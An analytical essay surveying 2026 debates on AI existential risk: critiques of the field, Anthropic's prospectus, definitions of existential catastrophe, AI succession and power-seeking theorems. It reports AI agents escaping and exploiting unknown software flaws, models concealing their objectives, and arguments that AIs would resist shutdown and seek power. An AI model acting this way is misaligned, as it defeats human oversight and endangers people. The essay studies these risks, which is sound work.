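- Existential ethics: which kinds of society would be better or worse, now and in the distant future.
- Catastrophic risks: what could cause a global disaster, and how likely it is.
- Extinction risks: what could contribute to the death of every human being.

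Scientists could then study pandemics or AI without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp would also ask how much a given hazard raises the overall chance of extinction, given how fragile the world already is, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk, because hazards combine. They want researchers to borrow methods from established work on risk assessment and to recruit from a wider range of people. They also want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys and organised deliberation.

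The division makes sense, because a virologist can estimate whether a virus could kill everyone without having a view on digital minds. The public's role is harder to specify. A citizens' assembly could decide whether faster medical progress justifies a 5% chance of extinction, but it couldn't find out whether the chance is 5%. Part of the criticism is also out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares now demand the kind of halt that Cremer and Kemp found lacking in Ord's book, and Coxon made a similar complaint about who gets to decide.

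### What 81 academic papers left out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for scholars' unstated assumptions about AI catastrophe. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic research, for articles in English that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 articles, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

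Many of these articles define AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test or victories at games such as chess. Bareis and colleagues think this casts AI as humanity's rival from the start. Many also link the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, and their writers tend to assume that machines will acquire these as they become more capable. Predictions with precise-looking numbers are also very common. One article suggests that a certain kind of AI agent could cut the probability of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make a guess look like a measurement and imply that somebody must act.

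Bareis and colleagues were most struck that almost none of the articles discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, investors, data centres and governments. In most of them, AI gets more powerful as if by itself. The few exceptions include an article by the philosopher David Thorstad on the physical limits to making better chips, and one that compares uncontrollable AI to corporations that already manipulate people for profit. Bareis and colleagues would like researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and states are building AI into society now.

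This is a useful description of journal articles up to 2024, but a much weaker criticism of the best arguments for the danger. Neither Carlsmith's argument nor MIRI's requires a conscious machine, and both appeared outside the journals. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they chose indexed journals in the hope of finding more rigorous arguments. Their cut-off also excludes everything written about the escapes of July 2026, as well as *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*, which deal at length with economies and armies.

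The review is also less careful about the people it criticises than about the articles. It credits Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and, by Brennan's account, that those who want to delay it have blood on their hands.

### Fear as a sales pitch

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball asks why so few journalists questioned Coxon's authority. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a better than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames the AI companies, which have spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Within that picture, the danger of the inventions is further proof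 of the men's brilliance. Ball thinks journalists should challenge the whole picture instead of arguing over percentages. He thinks the industry now believes its own myth, so he doesn't accuse it of lying.

Richard Seymour is blunter, arguing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world how important their work is and how much investment it deserves. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise contends that stories about rogue agents impress investors, and that the greater threat is the companies' damage to the environment. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls a partial precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the model later, and the main result was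 more curiosity about the company. The article also cites research going back to the 1940s that found people who admit the weaknesses of their case are more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience.

The obvious reply is that warning people your product could destroy humanity would be very odd marketing. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman offering him a Cursed Microwave, which cooks food perfectly but paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the salesman out and call the FBI.

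Smith's joke is about customers, but Seymour is talking about investors, who may buy shares in a product they wouldn't want at home. The warnings haven't put investors off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic wanted a valuation of $2 trillion in its stock market listing, about twice its previous one. But its revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, which explains investors' enthusiasm better than the warnings do. In the same article, Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, said that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason" to doubt that the company could keep growing.

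The marketing charge also can't explain the warnings of people with no AI to sell. MIRI wants the whole industry to stop, Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Even when a company profits from a warning, the warning may be true. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* treats insiders' probability estimates as late-night student talk but cautions other critics on the left against dismissing the whole alarm as a ploy.

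### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to tell investors what might go wrong, in a document called a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. In late September Reuters and other news organisations obtained a copy, in which the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that the draft devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to describing the business. SpaceX, which also builds AI, had devoted about 38 pages to its risks.

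The version Anthropic published on 26 October kept the warning. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it adds that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to tell how well aligned they are. It also says that the world's insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

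A Los Angeles Times columnist offered three explanations when the draft leaked. Anthropic might simply be prudent, it might be "doom-bragging" about the power of its product, or it might want to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Prudence is enough to explain it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, said that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before they go public. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a danger it knew about, and Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A sincere company and a cynical one would both have printed the sentence, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

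What the companies spend or give up is better evidence, but it is mixed. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, but the company has said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. On the other hand, OpenAI has made two decisions that look expensive for a publicity stunt. It held back a new model in late September after the model did badly in safety tests, and Sam Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were mounting.

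Talk of machines "going rogue" can serve a company in another way, by drawing attention away from the people responsible. The same columnist points out that OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames the humans who failed to set up a safe test. She is right about the blame, but the agents also found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. That ability is just as worrying even though the safeguards were off and the testing was careless.

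### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

The distraction charge is that attention to a hypothetical catastrophe takes time from harms that AI is already causing. An article in Undark suggested that companies might welcome this because talking about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than repairing present damage. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which answers that editorial, notes that discussion of existential risk had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The Los Angeles Times column lists present harms including job losses and pollution from data centres. Its gravest example is an American strike on an Iranian primary school that killed as many as 180 people. The column states that the military had relied on AI to identify the target.

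Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change what ordinary people worry about. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
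| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All were based on real headlines, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

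The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by a smaller amount in Study 3 that could easily have been chance. If the distraction charge were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In every group of Study 3, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

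In Study 2, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would appear true by luck. After the correction, a difference at least this large would arise about 5.1% of the time if the headlines had no effect, just missing the usual 5% threshold. They repeated the test with more people in Study 3 and found no significant effect.

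These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliament has to divide limited time among them and a foundation limited money. Five headlines are also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

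Bareis and colleagues are mainly concerned about institutions. They cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Critics said it steered American policy towards speculative threats and away from present ones. The governor vetoed it, so the bill shows that legislators spent time on existential warnings, but not that those warnings led to any gains at the expense of other causes. To settle the matter, someone would have to check whether the number of hearings, grants and news stories devoted to present harms fell after September 2026.

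## What counts as a permanent loss of potential

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Marks had written that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall found the words in brackets grimly funny and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

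Philosophers have offered several definitions of existential catastrophe, and each one handles at least one case badly. Some of these cases are contrived, but they still matter for AI, because many of the feared outcomes leave survivors and because machines that outlived humanity would be intelligent too.

### Extinction and nothing else

On the simplest definition, only extinction counts. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) like this definition because everyone understands it, and they advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean.

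Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity is bound to die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Our descendants might also evolve into a new species, or leave an uninhabitable Earth and live well on other planets, and neither would be a disaster. Greaves therefore describes the relevant kind of extinction as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's definition doesn't mention sentience, the ability to feel.

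The repaired definition still leaves out too much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a global totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption was the existential catastrophe and the regime wasn't, although most of the damage was done once the regime became inescapable. Greaves adds the cases of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a few survivors living at subsistence level for ever, and of climate change so extreme that the Earth can never again support many people.

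### Permanent and drastic loss

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable future development. Under this definition, if a regime that destroys this potential becomes inescapable, and a volcano later causes extinction, the catastrophe happens when the regime becomes inescapable.

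Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects what Toby Ord says in *The Precipice* about how much potential must be lost. Ord says that the greater part must be gone, with very little left, but he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He allows for some minor kinds of flourishing to remain, and for a remote chance of recovery. A permanent loss of, say, a fifth of humanity's potential would fall outside the definition, though it could still matter a great deal.

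An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to look catastrophic. Ord thinks that locking in the present state of the world would count if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may lose most of the life it could have had. Cremer and Kemp's fair but uninventive society would count for the same reason.

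Requiring the loss to be permanent causes more problems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example so that people have a slight chance of one day escaping the regime. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it does count, and people later escape and recover, a loss classed as permanent will have been temporary.

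A defender of Bostrom could try to solve this by defining "potential". Greaves considers three definitions. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. But a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime keeps the best future possible, so by this definition the takeover would destroy no potential. Taken literally, the definition implies that nothing could destroy potential, not even extinction, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity. This definition also underlies Carlsmith's puzzle about AI systems that have taken control and could still create a wonderful future if they wanted to.

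Potential could instead mean how well things would probably go if humanity behaved as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, since many of the worst futures are bad because people don't behave well. A dictatorship would look harmless if you assumed the dictator would make the best possible choices. That leaves expected value. She doesn't object to calling this "potential", but thinks it would be less confusing to drop the word.

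### A regime with a 5% chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. To see how this works, suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 units on average before the regime takes over. Under the regime it is worth nothing, but there is a 5% chance that people will escape and get the old prospects back. Just after the takeover, the expected value of the future is

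0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 100 | 5 | Down 95% |
| The last chance of escape then disappears | 5 | 0 | Down 100% |
| People escape instead | 5 | 100 | Up twentyfold |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever happens afterwards. If a catastrophe had to be permanent, nobody could tell on that day whether one had occurred, and an escape sixty years later would mean that none had. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people who escape have been through a catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before. The origin of life on Earth may have been another. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

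Oddly, their definition counts losing the last hope of escape as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the expected value that was left, even though that was only 5 units and the takeover destroyed 95. People comparing two existential catastrophes therefore need to know the total value each one destroyed as well as the fraction of the remaining expected value.

The answer can also depend on where you set the threshold. Suppose life under the regime is drab but not worthless, so that a future spent under it is worth 10 units. The expected value after the takeover is now

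0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

which is a loss of 85.5%. Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The drab regime is an existential catastrophe at 50% and not at 90%. She isn't troubled by this, because the concept itself is vague.

These definitions refer to an event, which is a harder problem for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. Suppose humanity hands over control in 45 small steps, each of which loses 5% of whatever expected value remains. By the end, about 10% (0.95⁴⁵) is left, though no single step was close to a catastrophe. One alternative that Greaves considers would capture the whole loss by comparing humanity's prospects at two dates. This would suit Kulveit and colleagues' scenario much better than a definition based on a single event.

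### Judging before or after the event

The answer in all these cases depends on when people make the judgement. Greaves also considers a definition based on what actually happens, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures this value relative to a future in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, people living under the regime could think it very likely that they had suffered an existential catastrophe, but they could not be certain while any chance of escape remained.

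Her counterexample is helping somebody across the road. The small delay can change who meets whom and which children are born, and a long chain of such accidents could lead to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Judged by its results, helping that person would then count as an existential catastrophe.

One reply is that the harm has to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. Greaves thinks this would exclude too much, because most of what makes extinction or a permanent dictatorship so bad is spread over the whole future that follows. Even the clearest examples would fail the test. A second reply is to accept the odd label. This would not lead to bad decisions, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to cause one. A third is to count only results that people could reasonably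 have predicted, but that is very close to judging the event in advance, which Greaves prefers.

Judging in advance also runs into trouble in a case Greaves calls "secret lock-in". Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Advanced AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only the dictator's inner circle knows this. The resistance puts its chance of victory at 70%, so the future seems to be worth 70 units. Then somebody steals a document proving that the regime can't be removed, and the figure drops to 0. Because the drop happens when the document is read, reading it could look like an existential catastrophe. Greaves would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the document only revealed it.

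To get this answer, she borrows a method from decision theory called counterfactual imaging, in which you evaluate an event by what it would change rather than what it would reveal. Finding a document doesn't strengthen the regime, so on this method the future is still worth 70 units after the discovery, and the discovery doesn't count. The method also resolves Carlsmith's worry about learning that the universe is smaller than we thought, since learning this would not shrink it.

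One more case persuaded Greaves to put permanence back in. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture. They have no descendants, and by 2200 life is back to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in human extinction. But nobody expects such a case, and the outcomes that worry people in practice would damage the whole future. She therefore settles on the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Permanent" has to mean that people at the time could expect life to be worse at every later date. If it meant that nobody ever did recover, the problem of the escape would return.

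### Torres's two kinds of extinction

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) questions the word "potential". A transhumanist may think humanity will fulfil its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it will do so by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does. No fact could settle which of them is right. "Intelligent life" is just as hard to define. If a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, it is unclear whether intelligent life would have survived.

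Torres also thought "permanent" was too strong, because it excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for a billion years if civilisation eventually recovers. The expected-value definition answers this objection well. It counts the loss of a large fraction of the value humanity could expect, whether or not the loss is permanent, and a billion lost years could easily be that large a loss.

Two stories raise stronger objections to defining existential catastrophe as just the end of our species. In one, our descendants evolve over millions of years into a species that Torres names *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, fitter and kinder than we are. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so under that definition this happy development is an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

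In the other story, engineers copy a religious extremist's mind into a supercomputer. The copy thinks far faster than humans do and makes many copies of itself, which rapidly become superintelligent. The copies exterminate humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily. By Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth survives and achieves nearly everything a transhumanist could want. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

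Greaves's definitions deal with good extinction, since they count any suitably intelligent and sentient descendants as part of humanity. Bad extinction is harder to handle. Bostrom can reply that he was talking about *desirable* development, and a universe run by murderous zealots isn't desirable. This reply works if the zealots' civilisation is as bad as its origins. If their society becomes a good one, Bostrom has to say that the murder of more than 8 billion people was an unspeakable crime but didn't destroy the potential of Earth-originating life.

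Torres's own solution is to specify who must suffer the catastrophe: either the people alive now or "any future population that we care about". The arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* is then not a catastrophe, because we might be glad to become it, but the arrival of the zealots is, because we do not want them to wipe us out. Torres offered this solution tentatively. It gives sensible answers to both stories, but the first objection still applies. The transhumanist and the anarcho-primitivist care about different populations, so they would now disagree about who "we" are instead of what "potential" means.

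### The value judgement inside the concept

The answer to Benthall's question depends on why extinction is bad. If it is bad mainly because of the people it kills, then a war that kills nearly everyone is similarly bad, but a dictatorship that kills nobody is not. If it is bad mainly because of the future it prevents, then the dictatorship is similarly bad, but the war may not be if the survivors rebuild.

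Greaves counts an outcome as an existential catastrophe if it would be about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She admits that this standard works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers doubt. One reason is that it isn't clear that anyone is harmed by never being born. Another is that preventing suffering may matter much more than adding happiness. Some also think humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better off without us. People who hold these views could still dread a worldwide dictatorship, but they would need a different standard to say how bad it would be.

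Bostrom admits that his definition rests on a value judgement, but he denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. An example with invented numbers shows how one could be good. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 100 units and a 90% chance of a miserable one worth −50.

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35

If the expected value of the future is negative, painless extinction, worth 0, would be an improvement. It would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's terms, because it would destroy our potential for a wonderful future. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition it would not be one, because expected value goes up. Few people are this gloomy about the future, but the example shows that someone can accept Bostrom's definition and still ask whether existential catastrophes are worth preventing.

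Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a definition free of value judgments might have advantages, partly because some scientists are wary of value-laden terms. She wasn't convinced, because the only purely descriptive definition anyone has proposed is extinction, which is too narrow. She would keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and have scientists study particular possibilities, such as an AI-backed dictatorship, in neutral language. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's plan for dividing up the field, although Greaves is much more comfortable with the original concept than they are.

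### When the survivors are machines

A superintelligent AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. If a machine can count as life, an AI that killed every human would not have annihilated Earth-originating intelligent life. Any argument that this was an existential catastrophe would have to rest on lost potential, which would depend on what the AI did next.

Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, being replaced by AI need not be a catastrophe. She thinks humans are special among the Earth's species because we are unusually intelligent and have an unusually high capacity for well-being. If our successors had both qualities, little of value might be lost. She is not recommending replacement, and an AI takeover by force would still involve billions of deaths.

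The most disturbing possibility is that the successors would be intelligent but incapable of well-being. They might prove theorems, build cities and settle other planets without feeling anything, so the change could look like a success while it was happening. Bostrom's "whimpers" could end this way, and Ord thinks people might even choose it. Convergence Analysis quotes his example of a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with "machines incapable of feeling" because we didn't realise how much less valuable they were.

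Greaves notes an exception. An unfeeling AI that replaced humanity might create large numbers of other beings who were conscious and happy, and the future would then still contain a great deal of value. She asks whether somebody's life goes well, which need not be the life of whoever is in charge.

Nobody has an agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, so any decision to hand over the world would be a gamble. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious, and that if they were, their future would be 60% as good as ours. An unconscious future is worth nothing. The expected value of their future, as a fraction of ours, is

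0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

so the handover would lose 70% of the expected value. This is an existential catastrophe if "a large fraction" means half, but not if it means nine tenths. Someone who was nearly certain that the machines were conscious would reach a very different answer, and so would someone who expected conscious machines to suffer, since that could be worse than having nobody there at all.

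The AI might also keep some of us, much as we keep pandas. A panda in a reserve or breeding center may be well fed and live longer than it would in the wild, but people decide how much forest pandas get and how many of them there can be. Suppose an AI kept eight billion people in similar comfort and used the rest of the accessible universe for something worthless. This case is probably the best test of what someone means by "similarly bad". On Bostrom's definition, nearly everything would be lost, even though nobody had died. A person who cares mainly about those eight billion would object to their captivity but might not think it comparable to their deaths.

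Now suppose the AI filled the rest of the universe with happy minds instead. The humans would be in the same position as before, but an impartial judge would have to say that most of the catastrophe had been avoided. Many people would disagree, because they think it matters what happens to humanity.

### People who would welcome successors

Some AI researchers think that humanity should gladly hand over to AI. Among them is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI with rewards. Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*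 reports another talk, in which he urged people not to resist the rise of AI or keep AI agents in an inferior position.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that humans will be succeeded by AI or by people enhanced with AI:

- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
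- They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four claims, but even if they are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton agrees that it could go well or badly, so he needs a separate argument for welcoming it.

Sutton argues that AI would be the latest of the universe's great stages. Dust formed stars, stars produced planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. People would design machines that can then design others, and these machines would be the first intelligent beings whose makers understood them. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see them as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He leans towards pride, partly because he thinks humanity's record so far is pretty bad.

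This account fits the AI of 2026 poorly. Engineers grow today's systems without understanding most of what happens inside them, much as Sutton says parents produce children. A new stage also isn't automatically a better one. Sutton tells us to take the point of view of the universe, but he doubts that there are universal values on which everyone can agree. Without some such value, it is hard to see why a universe with designers would be better than one with only dust.

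Patel objected that kinship guarantees nothing. The Nazis were human, yet we would be alarmed to hear that the next generation would be Nazis. Even someone who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children. They don't plan their children's careers, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

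Sutton answered that people should not feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first, and should attend to their own lives and families, over which they have more control. But he also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. It is important because it rules out the violent takeover that MIRI predicts and the coup by a few people with obedient AI. It might also rule out gradual disempowerment, if competition left people with no real alternative. Carlsmith, who is far more worried than Sutton, sets a similar condition for sharing power with AI.

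Others who look forward to successors want to be selective about them. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton as the guest, is part of a series on how we should define and create a "worthy successor". The phrase implies that some successors would be unworthy, and anyone who accepts this can also accept that being replaced by an unworthy one would be an existential catastrophe.

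### Humans in their own right

Many people will feel that this whole discussion is misguided, because they don't value humanity for its intelligence and well-being. Replacing humanity with something that had more of both would still be a loss to them, just as a mother would lose her child if the child were swapped for a brighter, happier one.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives this feeling a theoretical basis by arguing that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. If we value friendship, singing, jokes and family celebrations as people practise them, we have a reason to want them to continue, whether or not something else could produce more happiness. A universe full of contented machines might be good but contain nothing we had loved.

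The usual criticism of this view is that it is prejudice in favour of our own species, since it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on neurons. *Gedanken experimentus* strengthens the criticism, because hardly anyone minds being replaced very slowly by wiser and kinder descendants, so membership of *Homo sapiens* can't be what people care about. A defender could say that what matters is whether our successors came from us. But the extremist's copies in Torres's other story came from a human mind, and that doesn't make them any more welcome.

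A better reply is that people want continuity in the things they value, and a say in how those things change. *Gedanken experimentus* would grow gradually out of human lives and choices, while the extremist's copies would overrule them. On this view, some artificial successors might be acceptable if they carried on a good part of human culture and people had freely decided to make way for them. Discovering that the machines were conscious would strengthen the case for accepting them, but would not be enough on its own.

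The disagreement is easy to miss because everyone involved can say they oppose human extinction. Some use "human" to mean our species, and others use it to mean any worthy descendants we may have, including machines. One person could sign the Statement on AI Risk hoping that *Homo sapiens* will last for a very long time, while another could sign it hoping that AI will replace us only once it is good enough.

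## Whether advanced AI systems would act to take control

Sutton would accept a handover to AI only if people agreed to it, but an AI system might take control without their agreement. The usual reason for thinking so is the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that systems with many different goals would tend to seek power because power would help achieve those goals. For years its supporters relied on thought experiments. Some have since tried to prove it mathematically, and researchers can now also observe whether AI agents break rules when doing so would help them finish a task.

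### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that acts step by step. Each process has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper examines what optimal policies tend to have in common when the environment is known but the rewards are not.

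A tiny example gives the idea. A robot can switch itself off, in which case it stays off for ever, or it can stay on and settle in either the library or the garden. Only the final outcome matters to it. Now rank the three outcomes from 3 (best) to 1 (worst) in every possible order:

| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
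| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is the best option in four of the six cases, even if nobody has designed the robot to value survival. If the robot had 99 places to settle instead of two, switching off would be best in only one case in a hundred.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They compare two choices, where the first leads to options that include a copy of everything the second offers. Under certain conditions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the first choice as favour the second. They apply a related theorem, about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, to the video game Pac-Man. Under most ways of scoring the game, the best strategy avoids immediate death, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one can reach only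 one.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the most reward an agent could collect from a given state and average this over the possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward in the current state)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step compared with the step before. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that has stayed on and can still pick the library or the garden has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

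Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Designers also try to choose good rewards rather than drawing them at random. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the step that matters most for the takeover argument.

### What the theorems leave out

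The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concentrates on three. His underlying objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that predicting an existential catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of intelligent agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and thinks its leading defenders haven't established it.

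He argues that the result about shutdown doesn't explain why an AI would try to take over in the first place. If it were already trying, people would want to switch it off, and whether it resisted would matter a great deal.

He also shows that the counting can easily favor the opposite conclusion. He replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a set of, say, eight connected rooms that the robot can never leave and where all it can do is count sheep. Eight of the ten outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most goals would lead the robot to lock itself up. If that is right, developers have an easy fix. If a clever robot would instead see that eight rooms of sheep are no better than one, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

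Thorstad's remaining objection is that a result about "most" reward functions doesn't show how an agent is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of reassigning the values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an AI with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training.

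This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it assumes that training will instil roughly the right values, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Turner and colleagues' model can't settle that disagreement because it leaves out how an agent acquires its goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found some support for Bostrom's predictions, as such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open. But these tendencies may be slight, and Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, accepts that Gallow's result shows only biases and doesn't guarantee how an agent would act.

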